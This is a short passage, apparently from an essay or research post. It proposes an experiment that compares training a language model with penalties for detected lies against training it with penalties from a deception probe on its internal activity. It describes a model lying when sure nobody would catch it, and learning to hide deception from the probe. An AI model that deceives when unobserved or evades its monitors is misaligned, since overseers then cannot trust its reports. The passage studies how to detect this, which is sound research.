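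Engineers don't have to wait for any of these results. They could train one copy of a model with a penalty for detected lies and another with a penalty whenever a probe finds signs of deception in its internal activity. They would then test both on tasks where the model could be sure that nobody would catch it lying, using evidence of honesty not used in training. If the second copy stayed honest, thought-based rewards would look promising. If it lied in a way the probe missed, the penalty would have taught it to hide deception from the probe, just as a penalty for detected lies can teach a model to avoid getting caught.
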